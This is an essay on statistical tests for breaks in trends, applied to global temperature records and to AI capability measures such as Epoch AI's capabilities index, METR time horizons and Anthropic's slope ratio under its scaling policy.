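The argument from infinite horizons doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Suppose horizons double every 4.5 months until they reach one working month, and each doubling after that is 10% shorter than the last. The horizon still becomes infinite, but after 87 months instead of the 45 it would take if the doublings shortened from the start. Until the horizon reached one working month, the data would follow a plain exponential.

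Lifland's May 2025 revision allowed for such delays. Superexponential growth started immediately in only 25% of simulations but began eventually in about 90%. titotal found the delayed start hard to justify because no trend in existing data could support it. However, a delayed start fits the authors' reasoning better than the original curve did, because that reasoning is mostly about long tasks. Its date, however, depends almost entirely on judgement.

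The observed speedup does not establish the authors' curve, as they acknowledged in December 2025, because the curve requires doubling times to keep shrinking. On the 10% curve, doubling times fall from 4.5 months in early 2025 to about 2.3 months at the end of 2026 and one month in early 2028.

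## How tests for a break in a trend work

A bend in a chart may reflect a real change in the rate of progress or just a run of lucky scores. Any noisy series that rises steadily has stretches that look steeper, so an analyst who claims an acceleration needs to show that the bend is larger than noise alone would produce. Statisticians and economists have developed formal tests for this, and most compare how well one straight line fits the data with how well two do.

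### A break at a date fixed in advance

The standard test is named after the economist Gregory Chow. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out how to check whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. To test a trend for a break at a given date, an analyst fits one line to all n points, then fits separate lines to the points before and after the date. The separate lines never fit worse, because they could both coincide with the single line. The test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

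F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. A straight line has two coefficients, its level and its slope, so k is 2.

Suppose a series has 15 models, and splitting the line reduces the squared error from 100 to 60. F is (40/2) / (60/11), or 3.7. If there were no break and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would be at least this large about 6% of the time. Even a 40% reduction therefore falls just short of significance at the 5% level, which would require a 42% reduction.

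These percentages hold only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. For example, the date when reasoning models arrived meets this condition if the analyst would have tested it whatever the chart looked like.

### Searching for the date

Analysts usually notice a bend first and then test it. They have picked the date, out of all the possible ones, where the noise looks most like a break, so F is too large. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, compare this to rolling two dice until both show a one and then treating that roll as evidence that the dice are loaded.

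The economist Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic at every candidate date and using the largest value. This largest value needs a higher threshold than a single F does, and Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected an error in the original table and recalculated the rest from 100,000 simulations instead of 10,000. The thresholds are for the Wald statistic, which is roughly k times F. With two coefficients free to change, they are:

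| Dates searched | 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 5.99 |
| Middle 70% of the series | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% of the series | 12.80 |

If the break date is fixed in advance, chance alone would produce a value of 11.72 or more only about 0.3% of the time. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of the data for a break, the 10% threshold is 10.00. An analyst who searches but still uses the fixed-date threshold of 5.99 will therefore find false breaks well over 10% of the time.

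The search leaves out dates near the ends of the series because a line through two or three points can fit them almost perfectly by chance. As *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* explains, Andrews showed that without this trimming the usual test statistics grow without limit as the series gets longer.

For trend lines, 11.72 is only a rough guide. Andrews assumed that the explanatory variables have a stable distribution over time, but in a trend the explanatory variable is time itself, which keeps rising. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended the method to trends. The thresholds are also too low for short series. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) tested a regression for forecasting US GDP, with seven coefficients and about 200 quarterly observations from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic was 27, which gives a p-value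 of 0.008 under Andrews's large-sample theory. Hansen then kept the explanatory variables, replaced the outcomes with random numbers that contained no break, and repeated the search on each simulated series. About 10.6% of them had a statistic at least as large as the real one. With only 15 AI models, an analyst has far fewer observations and should run such a simulation instead of relying on the table.

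### Joined lines, jumps and several breaks

Chow's two lines need not meet, so the fitted trend can jump at the break. Segmented regression joins them instead. If the break is at date c, the model is

y = a + bt before c, and y = a + bt + d(t − c) after c

where d is the change in slope. A widely used method by the statistician Vito Muggeo finds c step by step. It starts from a guess, fits two lines that may jump there, moves c to the date where those lines cross, and repeats this until the jump disappears.

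Whether to join the two lines at the break or fit them separately should depend on what could have caused the break. A switch to a new set of tasks could cause a jump by shifting all later scores at once. Faster growth in spending would change the slope without a jump. If the lines are joined, a real jump may show up as a change in slope. Separate lines avoid this, but they have an extra coefficient that can fit noise.

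Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for series with several breaks. It first tests one break against none. If that break is significant, it tests whether a second improves the fit enough, and so on. Breaks must be a minimum distance apart. If each line must cover at least three models, a series of 15 models has 10 possible positions for one break and 28 possible pairs of positions for two.

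Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, points out that the theory behind Bai and Perron's thresholds excludes trends, and that their algorithm for finding break dates fails when the lines must join. Allowing too few breaks can also produce a wrong date. In one of Doornik's simulations, the slope rises by the same amount a third and two-thirds of the way through. If an analyst allows only one joined break and there is little noise, the best fit puts it halfway between the two, where the slope didn't change, and more data do not correct this. When the level jumps instead of the slope changing, a single break settles on one of the true dates.

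Even when a break is real, its date can be very uncertain. Hansen dated a sharp fall in the variability of US growth to the third quarter of 1983. One standard method gave a 90% confidence interval from the second to the fourth quarter of that year, while another gave 1980 to 1993. For the doubtful break in the GDP regression, the best estimate of the date was the end of 1980, which fell outside the second method's interval of 1981 to 2011.

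### Bayesian changepoint models

A Bayesian changepoint model gives every possible date a probability. If the prior treats all dates as equally likely and is vague about the lines, and the errors are normal, the weight of a date is roughly proportional to

S^(−n/2)

where S is the squared error with a break at that date. In a series of 15 models, a date with 7% more squared error than the best one still has about 60% as much weight. The probability therefore usually spreads over many dates.

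*Change points of global temperature* (2015) applied a model of this kind to global temperature, and Rahmstorf and colleagues updated the analysis with data up to 2016. They put the start of the current warming trend in NASA's record at 1969, with a 95% interval from 1964 to 1975. The interval spans 11 years even though the break is very clear and the record covers more than a century.

A model that assumes exactly one break will return a distribution of break dates even for a perfectly straight trend, so the analyst also has to compare it with a model that has no break.

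### What the BIC requires with 15 points

Many analysts make that comparison with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each added parameter. For a least-squares fit with p parameters, it is, up to a constant,

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln n

and the model with the lower value wins. A joined break adds two parameters, the date and the second slope. With 15 points, this costs 2 × ln 15, or 5.4 units. The break wins if

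15 × ln(S without break / S with break) > 5.4

which means that the squared error must fall by at least 30%. If the analyst forgets to count the date as a parameter, 17% is enough.

If the date and the second slope were both ordinary parameters, a 30% reduction would correspond to an F of about 2.4 and a p-value near 14%. A break can therefore improve the BIC without being significant at the 5% level. But the date has no meaning when the slope doesn't change, so the usual F table doesn't apply exactly.

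The table below compares the BIC with 5% tests for 15 points. When the break date is searched for, the threshold for separate lines is Andrews's 11.72. For joined lines, it is 3.11, from *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024). This second threshold applies to the change in slope divided by its standard error, and would be 2.01 without the search. The 11.72 and 3.11 thresholds come from longer series, so the last row is approximate.

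| Rule | Fall in squared error needed, joined lines | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test, date fixed in advance | 28% | 42% |
| BIC, date counted as a parameter | 30% | 42% |
| 5% test, date found by searching | about 45% | at least 52% |

With 15 points, the BIC is hardly stricter than a test for a break at a date fixed in advance, so it makes almost no allowance for the search for a break date. Its penalty grows with the number of points. With about 70 points and lines that join at the break, it is roughly as strict as a 5% test that allows for the search.

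A BIC difference of D units corresponds to odds of about e^(D/2) in favour of the better model, if both were equally likely beforehand. With 15 points, a joined break that reduces the squared error by 40% is favoured by 2.2 units, or odds of only three to one.

### What goes wrong in AI series

The most recent break is usually the one forecasters care about, and it is the hardest to detect. Suppose that n models appear at even intervals over T years, each with an independent error of standard deviation s, and that a fraction q of the period comes before the break. For joined lines, the standard error of the change in slope is approximately

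SE(d) = (s/T) × √(3 / (n × q³ × (1 − q)³))

With 15 models over six years and errors of half a doubling, the standard error of the change in slope is 0.30 doublings a year for a break in the middle and 0.72 for a break one year before the end. When the break date is searched for, the threshold is 3.11 standard errors, so the estimated slope would have to change by about 0.9 doublings a year in the first case and 2.2 in the second to pass the test. A true change of that size would pass only about half the time.

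#### Dependent errors and uneven gaps

These calculations assume independent errors. If each error carries over a fraction φ of the one before, the true standard errors in a long series are larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of about

√((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))

For φ = 0.5 this is 1.7, so an apparent ratio of 3.1 is really about 1.8. Beaulieu and colleagues showed the effect on temperature data. When they used a model that allowed jumps and wrongly treated the errors as independent, they found several false breaks after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. These breaks disappeared once they allowed for dependence between the errors.

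Errors in AI series are dependent because the models share tasks and are selected as record holders. Successive models from one developer also share data and training methods, which adds to the dependence. An analyst can estimate φ, but with 15 points the standard error is about 0.26, so even an estimate of 0.5 is barely distinguishable from zero.

Uneven release dates add to the problem. The usual correction assumes equal time steps, but one pair of models may be released a week apart and the next pair eight months apart. Long gaps also make a break harder to date. With separate lines before and after the break, every break date between two successive releases gives exactly the same fit, because it divides the models in the same way. The data therefore cannot show when in an eight-month gap the break occurred.

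#### Smooth curves and random walks

A smooth acceleration can also produce a significant result in a test for a break. For evenly spaced points on a quadratic curve, two joined lines that meet in the middle remove 94% of the squared error left by a single straight line. Suppose the growth rate rises smoothly over six years by a total of 2.2 doublings a year, the gap between METR's trends from 2019 and from 2024. The quadratic and the best pair of lines then typically differ by an eighth of a doubling, a quarter of the error assumed for a single horizon. A significant result is therefore evidence against one straight line, but it does not show that the change was sudden. This matters for forecasts because the quadratic keeps accelerating, while the second line does not.

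A random walk can look like a break too. In a random walk with an upward drift, each gain is partly luck, and the luck is permanent because the next gain starts from wherever the last one ended. This is plausible for AI, since developers build each model on what they learned from earlier ones. For example, a series of 15 record holders has 14 gains, seven in each half. If each gain averages 0.9 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.9, the total gains in the two halves will differ by at least four doublings about a quarter of the time. The series might rise by 4.3 doublings in the first half and 8.3 in the second, even though the process didn't change. A test that assumes independent errors around a line would often find a break in a series like this.

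An analyst can also mistake a broken trend for a random walk. Perron showed in 1989 that standard tests often fail to reject a random walk when the data actually follow a straight trend with one break. Once Perron allowed for a single break, such as the crash of 1929, the tests rejected a random walk for most of the US economic series examined. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends as one of the field's three major advances in the preceding fifteen years. These tests need long series, however, and 15 models are far too few. An analyst can at least run the simulations for a break test on random walks as well as on straight lines with independent noise, and report both p-values.

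### The pause and the surge in global temperature

Climate scientists have had similar arguments about global temperature, where the data series are much longer and evenly spaced. The planet has warmed by nearly 0.2°C per decade since the 1970s. After the very hot year of 1998, warming seemed to pause, and scientists published many papers trying to explain why. In HadCRUT4, a widely used temperature record, the rate was 0.17°C per decade from 1972 to 2000 but only 0.03°C per decade from 2001 to 2014.

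Rahmstorf and colleagues tested this by simulating 10,000 series with a constant trend and the same amount of noise. A 14-year period chosen at random had a less than 2% chance of warming that slowly, but 31% of the simulated series contained at least one such period. For the milder slowdown in NASA's record, the figure was 73%.

The claimed pause also depended on letting the trend line jump at the break. Two separate lines through the HadCRUT4 data have visibly different slopes, but Chow's test gave a p-value of 0.064 for a break in 2001, even without correcting for the search for a break date. For the record from the US agency NOAA, the p-value was 0.295. When the lines had to join, none of the five records showed a break with even 80% confidence. The changepoint model found no break after 1980 in any of them.

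#### A surge since about 2013

Record heat in 2023 raised the question of whether warming had sped up. Beaulieu and colleagues examined four temperature records up to 2023 and found no break after the 1970s. In a later version of one record, HadCRUT, the strongest candidate for a break since 1970 was 2012, when the slope rose by 53%, from 0.19 to 0.29°C per decade. That change was only 1.53 standard errors, too small to be significant even if the date had been fixed in advance. Because the date was found by searching the data, the slope would have had to double to be significant. A surge that began in 1990 would have had to raise the slope by 67% to be detectable in 2024, and one that began in 2015 would have had to raise it by 133%. They stressed that a smaller surge could have happened without being detectable yet.

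Reducing the noise in temperature data made a break easier to detect. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) estimated the effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific) and subtracted them from five global temperature records. All five adjusted records had a significant break in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence after allowing for the search over possible break dates. The unadjusted data fell short of 95%, even with 2024 included. The result depended partly on the newest data, since only two of the five adjusted records reached 95% without 2023 and 2024.

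In *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, Triacca and Pasini (2026) objected that Foster and Rahmstorf had not fully accounted for dependent errors. They repeated the analysis with Quandt's test and a more detailed model of the errors, and found breaks at almost the same dates, all significant at the 1% level. In the unadjusted data, only NOAA's record had a significant break (p = 0.037).

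The adjustment is harder to check. Robert Lund, a co-author of Beaulieu's paper, objected in Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* that Foster and Rahmstorf had ignored the uncertainty in their corrections. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, makes the same criticism but considers the methods generally sound. Climate models also show faster warming after 2012, averaging 0.30°C per decade compared with 0.18°C in the 13 years before, though the results of individual simulations overlap. The most likely cause is a reduction in air pollution that had been cooling the planet. This independent evidence makes a real acceleration more plausible than the temperature data alone do. In Tandon's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (2026), Beaulieu found the agreement between the five records reassuring but warned that the acceleration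 may be temporary.

Foster and Rahmstorf also fitted a quadratic to the adjusted data, and it too was significantly better than a straight line. For NASA's record, the quadratic gave a current warming rate of 0.27°C per decade, while the broken line gave 0.36°C. They pointed out that the two curves cannot both be right, and preferred the broken line for estimating the current rate because it agreed better with straight lines fitted to successive ten-year periods.

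## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

Most of the argument about breaks in AI progress concerns 2024. Several analysts have fitted two lines to the Epoch Capabilities Index or to METR's time horizons, and their breaks fall between March and October of that year. The second line is usually 1.4 to 2 times as steep as the first. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but several of the breaks come months before OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024.

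### How soon benchmarks could reveal an acceleration

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly benchmark scores would reveal a sudden acceleration, such as one caused by AI systems taking over AI research. In a typical simulation, 600 models spread over ten years improve at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. Each model is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, then fitted a line with one break to the record holders, estimating the date of the break as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio (the slope after the break divided by the slope before it) exceeded a threshold.

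With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one. But the method also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that contained none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Both the quick detection and the false alarms probably occur because the threshold ignores the standard error of the ratio of the two slopes, so a few lucky scores near the end can make a short second line look twice as steep. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a reported acceleration would multiply the odds that a real one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

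On real scores since 2023, the method found a break in March or April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. This is just under the threshold of two, so it did not count as a detection under the paper's rule. Adding about 100 benchmark results from before 2023 moved the break to mid-2024 and lowered the ratio to about 1.7. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further. Epoch AI adds in its summary of the paper that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

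### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

Epoch AI later ran a similar analysis on the ECI itself, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two joined lines for each and kept the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

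These rates are close to the earlier ones. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, a gap that Ho and colleagues put at 0.84 of their units, so their slopes convert to about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. This agreement adds little evidence for a break, because the two analyses share most of their models and benchmarks.

Adding the break lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which implies that it removed about 41% of the squared error. For 17 points and two joined lines, a test at the 5% level that allows for the search over break dates requires a reduction of about that size, so the result is borderline. The test assumes independent errors, and the break might well not be significant under a stricter test that allows for correlated errors.

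Epoch AI also resampled the 17 record holders 2,000 times with replacement. The model with a break had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. A typical sample leaves out six of the record holders and repeats others, so this is good evidence that the break doesn't depend on one or two of them. The resampling does not measure how often a straight trend with noise would produce an equally convincing break. Measuring that would require simulating straight trends, as climate scientists did for the supposed pause in warming.

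#### The scores from before 2023

Epoch AI warns that ECI scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. These scores matter here because only six of the 17 record holders came out before the break, and four of those date from before 2023. The uncertainty intervals for these four are 18 to 33 points wide, or at least two years of progress at the earlier rate.

The first line also averages a fast stretch and a slow one. Scores rose by almost 15 points between DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and GPT-3.5 in March 2022, but by 8 points over the next two years. If the series began with GPT-3.5, the early rate would be about 4 points a year instead of 8, and the acceleration would look much larger.

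From GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the index rose by 5 points a year. If GPT-3.5's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the rise would be 11 points a year, and most of the acceleration would disappear. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the data from before 2023 does not change its conclusions much, but the slope before the break then depends on even fewer models.

### The break in METR's time horizons

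Kwa and colleagues found little acceleration in METR's data when they compared the growth of time horizons since 2023 with growth since 2019. Using data that included later models, Epoch AI found that this growth had sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Two joined lines also have a better BIC than one for the models that set records on METR's tasks. In thousands of repetitions that each left out a random 20% of the points, two lines usually still had the better BIC. The median break date across these repetitions is 2024.31, or late April. Half of the dates fall between late February and early May 2024, and 90% fall between the start of 2023 and mid-May 2024.

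One objection is that the BIC is an arbitrary way to weigh a straight line against a broken one. It would be better to state the odds beforehand and update them on the data. Epoch AI's ECI analysis reports that the data favour the break by a factor of 5.7, so someone who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a single line would end with odds of only 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break.

Another objection is that the position of the joint is unstable, especially when the two slopes are similar, because moving it then hardly changes the fit. The repeated fits partly support this, since their dates are tightly bunched on the later side but stretch back more than a year on the earlier side. These fits also understate the uncertainty, because they drop points from the same measurements and never draw new errors. Epoch AI's date for METR's data, October 2024, is about five months later than 95% of the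 dates from these fits.

### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader study, which judged curves by how well they predicted later data. It used four measures of capability:

| Measure | Basis | First forecasts use data up to |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | many benchmarks, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022 | June 2024 |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a log scale | the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks | January 2024 |
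| Mathematics index | individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock AIME exam and MathArena | September 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 index | machine learning problems for which models write code | January 2025 |

The study used four versions of each data set. One kept only models that set a record on release. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turned the record holders into daily series, one by carrying the best score forward until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight lines prevent a run of frequent releases from looking like faster progress merely because there are more points.

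Epoch AI then fitted eight curves. One was a single straight line, and another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. A third was either a single line or two joined lines, chosen using the BIC. The remaining five were smooth curves: a line with a logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. These five could bend upwards but not downwards, so the study did not test for a gradual slowdown.

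Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting each one to the early data, measuring its errors on later models, then adding one more observation and repeating. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. It also checked whether leaving out a single observation, or a 10% block of a daily series, would change which curve ranked first.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On each measure alone, however, several upward-bending curves predicted about as well. Epoch AI therefore concluded that these three measures had clearly accelerated, but that it could not determine the current growth rate precisely. These conclusions held for all four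 ways of preparing the data.

The separate lines have had only a limited test as forecasts, because they were identical to the single line until the first reasoning model came out. Their advantage over it comes only from later forecasts, and nobody could have used them in June 2024 to predict the jump.

The three measures also overlap. The ECI includes three of the test sets used in the mathematics index, and Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict METR's horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated measures would be.

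WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration was limited to certain kinds of tasks.

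### Splitting the models by type

Epoch AI updated the comparison with ECI scores from 1 September 2026. The frontier of reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The frontier of other models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On the day o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

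Sorting models by type has advantages over searching for a break date. The analyst does not need a stricter threshold to allow for the search, and the two lines can show a jump as well as a change of slope. Both types of model also came out between September 2024 and February 2025, so the analyst can compare them over the same months.

But choosing the categories after seeing the scores is also a form of searching. By 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models had done well, and an analyst could have sorted the models by developer, size or training method instead. The categories also depend partly on release date. Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. From March 2025 onwards, the split therefore cannot separate the effect of reasoning from anything else that changed at about that time.

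The two rates also describe mostly different periods. The same ECI scores give these rates for shorter stretches of each frontier:

| Stretch | Type | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, March 2023 – February 2024 | other | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February – June 2024 | other | 3.5 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5, June 2024 – February 2025 | other | 7.6 | 11 |
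| o1-mini to GPT-5, September 2024 – August 2025 | reasoning | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, August 2025 – June 2026 | reasoning | 12.5 | 15 |

The rate of 6 points a year for other models averages one almost flat year and one fast year. A straight line through their record holders from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises by about 11 points a year. Reasoning models improved about 1.3 times as fast as that, compared with more than twice as fast as the 6-point average. Claude 3 Opus is a convenient starting point because it comes at the end of the flat year, but starting with the next record holder, GPT-4 Turbo, gives nearly the same slope.

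The flat year may be partly noise. GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130 points, so its true score may have been a few points below its estimate, which would mean more progress in 2023. But even from the bottom of that interval, the rise to Claude 3 Opus would be only about 6 points a year.

### Why the break comes before o1-preview

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break in the ECI ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before o1-preview came out. This doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the interval assumes that the trend lines before and after the break meet. If reasoning models made the ECI jump, that assumption would put the break too early.

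Epoch AI's two lines show how large this error could be. They are 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and their slopes differ by almost 8 points a year, so if extended backwards they meet about seven months earlier, in early February. A joined fit to a jump like this has to start the steeper line before the jump, so a real change in September could easily produce an estimated break in spring.

But the scores themselves also rose faster before September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was not a reasoning model, but it scored 3.5 points higher than Claude 3 Opus, released four months earlier. On METR's tasks, its time horizon was 19 minutes, about twice GPT-4o's 9 minutes and close to o1-preview's 22. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October.

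Progress most likely picked up in spring 2024 and got a further boost from reasoning models that autumn. The base-ability curve that Ge and colleagues fitted is steepest in November 2024, which is consistent with this, though their method tends to put the steepest point late.

### Possible causes of the faster pace

Several changes happened around the time scores began rising faster, so the dates alone don't show which of them were responsible. Epoch AI notes that, over the same few months, developers began using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning after the main training run, and models began writing out their reasoning. The term "reasoning model" covers all of these changes.

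#### Reasoning training

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its non-reasoning model V3 and released the two less than a month apart, so they offer an unusually direct comparison. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI, which is more than a year of progress at the rate of 6 points a year. This is strong evidence that reasoning training can cause a jump, but much weaker evidence about the slope afterwards, which depends on how much each later model improves on the last.

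The gain on METR's tasks was smaller. R1's horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, an increase of 50%. By the relation Ho and colleagues fitted between their scores and METR's horizons, a 6.6-point gain should have nearly tripled the horizon. This discrepancy may be chance, since it comes from one pair of models with wide intervals, but it suggests that reasoning helps more on the ECI's benchmarks than on METR's longer tasks.

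#### More computing power per answer

Part of the advantage of reasoning models comes from the extra text they write for each question, but not all of it. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o stops improving at a horizon of about ten minutes, however much it writes, while GPT-5 reaches more than two hours. GPT-5 is therefore a better model, as well as more expensive to run. Forecasts should separate gains from better models from gains from extra computation, because users pay for the extra computation every time, and developers cannot keep multiplying it as easily as they did at first.

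#### Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt, as it can for most programming and mathematics problems. All three measures that accelerated mostly test these subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming for its time, and some observers suspected that Anthropic had already used this kind of training. If so, reinforcement learning could explain part of the rise in spring 2024 as well as the later rise.

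WeirdML complicates this explanation because a computer can check its answers too. Easy checking therefore does not guarantee faster progress. Developers may also need to train models on similar tasks and give them enough attempts and tools.

#### A change in the tests

The shift towards reasoning benchmarks since 2024 could have produced some of the acceleration. The newer benchmarks also have steeper estimated slopes, about 1.5 times those of older ones on average, so they separate models over a narrower range of ability. The ECI allows benchmarks to have different slopes but assumes they all follow the same S-shape. If they don't, adding many new benchmarks at once could bend the index's trend.

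METR's suite similarly joins very short tasks to longer ones, so the two measures could share the same kind of error. This probably has little effect on recent horizons, though, and METR's change of tasks in January 2026 did more to steepen the trend.

For the ECI, Ho and colleagues checked whether models score higher on benchmarks that major developers report than on those they do not, using only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This makes heavy tuning to particular benchmarks less likely, but it does not show whether the new benchmarks as a group favour reasoning models. It is hard to test for such a bias with individual benchmarks from before 2024, because recent models score close to the maximum on many of them.

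#### A temporary catch-up

Developers may also have sped up progress by expanding reinforcement learning from a very small scale. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already increased the computing power used for it about a millionfold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. They cannot repeat this, because another millionfold increase would raise the total cost about a millionfold. If this explanation is right, the faster pace should not last.

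The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown up to June 2026. The reasoning frontier rose about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5, which also counts against a smooth acceleration that had continued since 2024. By 1 September 2026 no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score, but a 12-week gap is not unusual. The reasoning frontier went almost 15 weeks without a new record between o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025.

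## Anthropic's slope ratio and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the slope of a capability trend in a safety decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. To judge the second condition, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

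The version of the policy in force since July 2026 compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Acceleration from more computing power does not count. In early November Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

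### How Anthropic calculates the ratio

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The ratio uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not comparable with scores on the public index.

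Anthropic took the best score of each Claude model, kept only the models that set a new record, and compared the slopes before and after a breakpoint. It tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, so all of them lie near the end of the series. Epoch AI instead searched for the best-fitting date.

Anthropic estimated the error in each score by repeating the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. Anthropic found that the ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method.

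### How the breakpoint changes the ratio

Two of the three breakpoints gave these results, in AECI points per year:

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

One ratio is just below the policy's factor of two, and the other is more than twice as high. Almost all of the difference comes from the slope after the break, since the slope before it hardly changes. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is based on two models released two months apart, so its slope of 67.4 points a year reflects a rise of only about 11 points.

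Errors in the scores can change the slope a lot over such a short period. The 95% intervals that Anthropic later published for two similar models were 8 and 9 points wide, which implies a standard error of about two points. With independent errors of that size, the slope after Opus 4.6 could be from 34 to 101 points a year, and the ratio from 2.2 to 6.4. The slope after Opus 4.5 could be from 14 to 44 points a year, and the ratio from 0.9 to 2.8, a range that includes 1, a constant pace. The true ranges are probably somewhat narrower, because the models share many benchmarks and some of the error cancels.

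The release date affects the ratio as much. The ratio is 4.28, but it would have been 2.9 if Mythos Preview had come out a month later with the same score, and 8.4 if it had come out a month earlier. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for weeks before the announcement, so more than one date is defensible.

### Later models and the old trend

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line with a slope of 13.6 points a year to the eight record holders up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so was not a record holder.

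Leaving it out raises the slope ratio considerably. If Opus 4.6 lay on the line, the slope from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 3.6 times the earlier one, while a line through all three models is only 2.2 times as steep as the earlier one. The exclusion is reasonable for a measure of the best available model, but the Opus models are better evidence of whether Anthropic's methods were improving faster, since Mythos began a new family. The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.8, was also on the old trend and, according to its *System Card* (2026), did not advance the frontier either.

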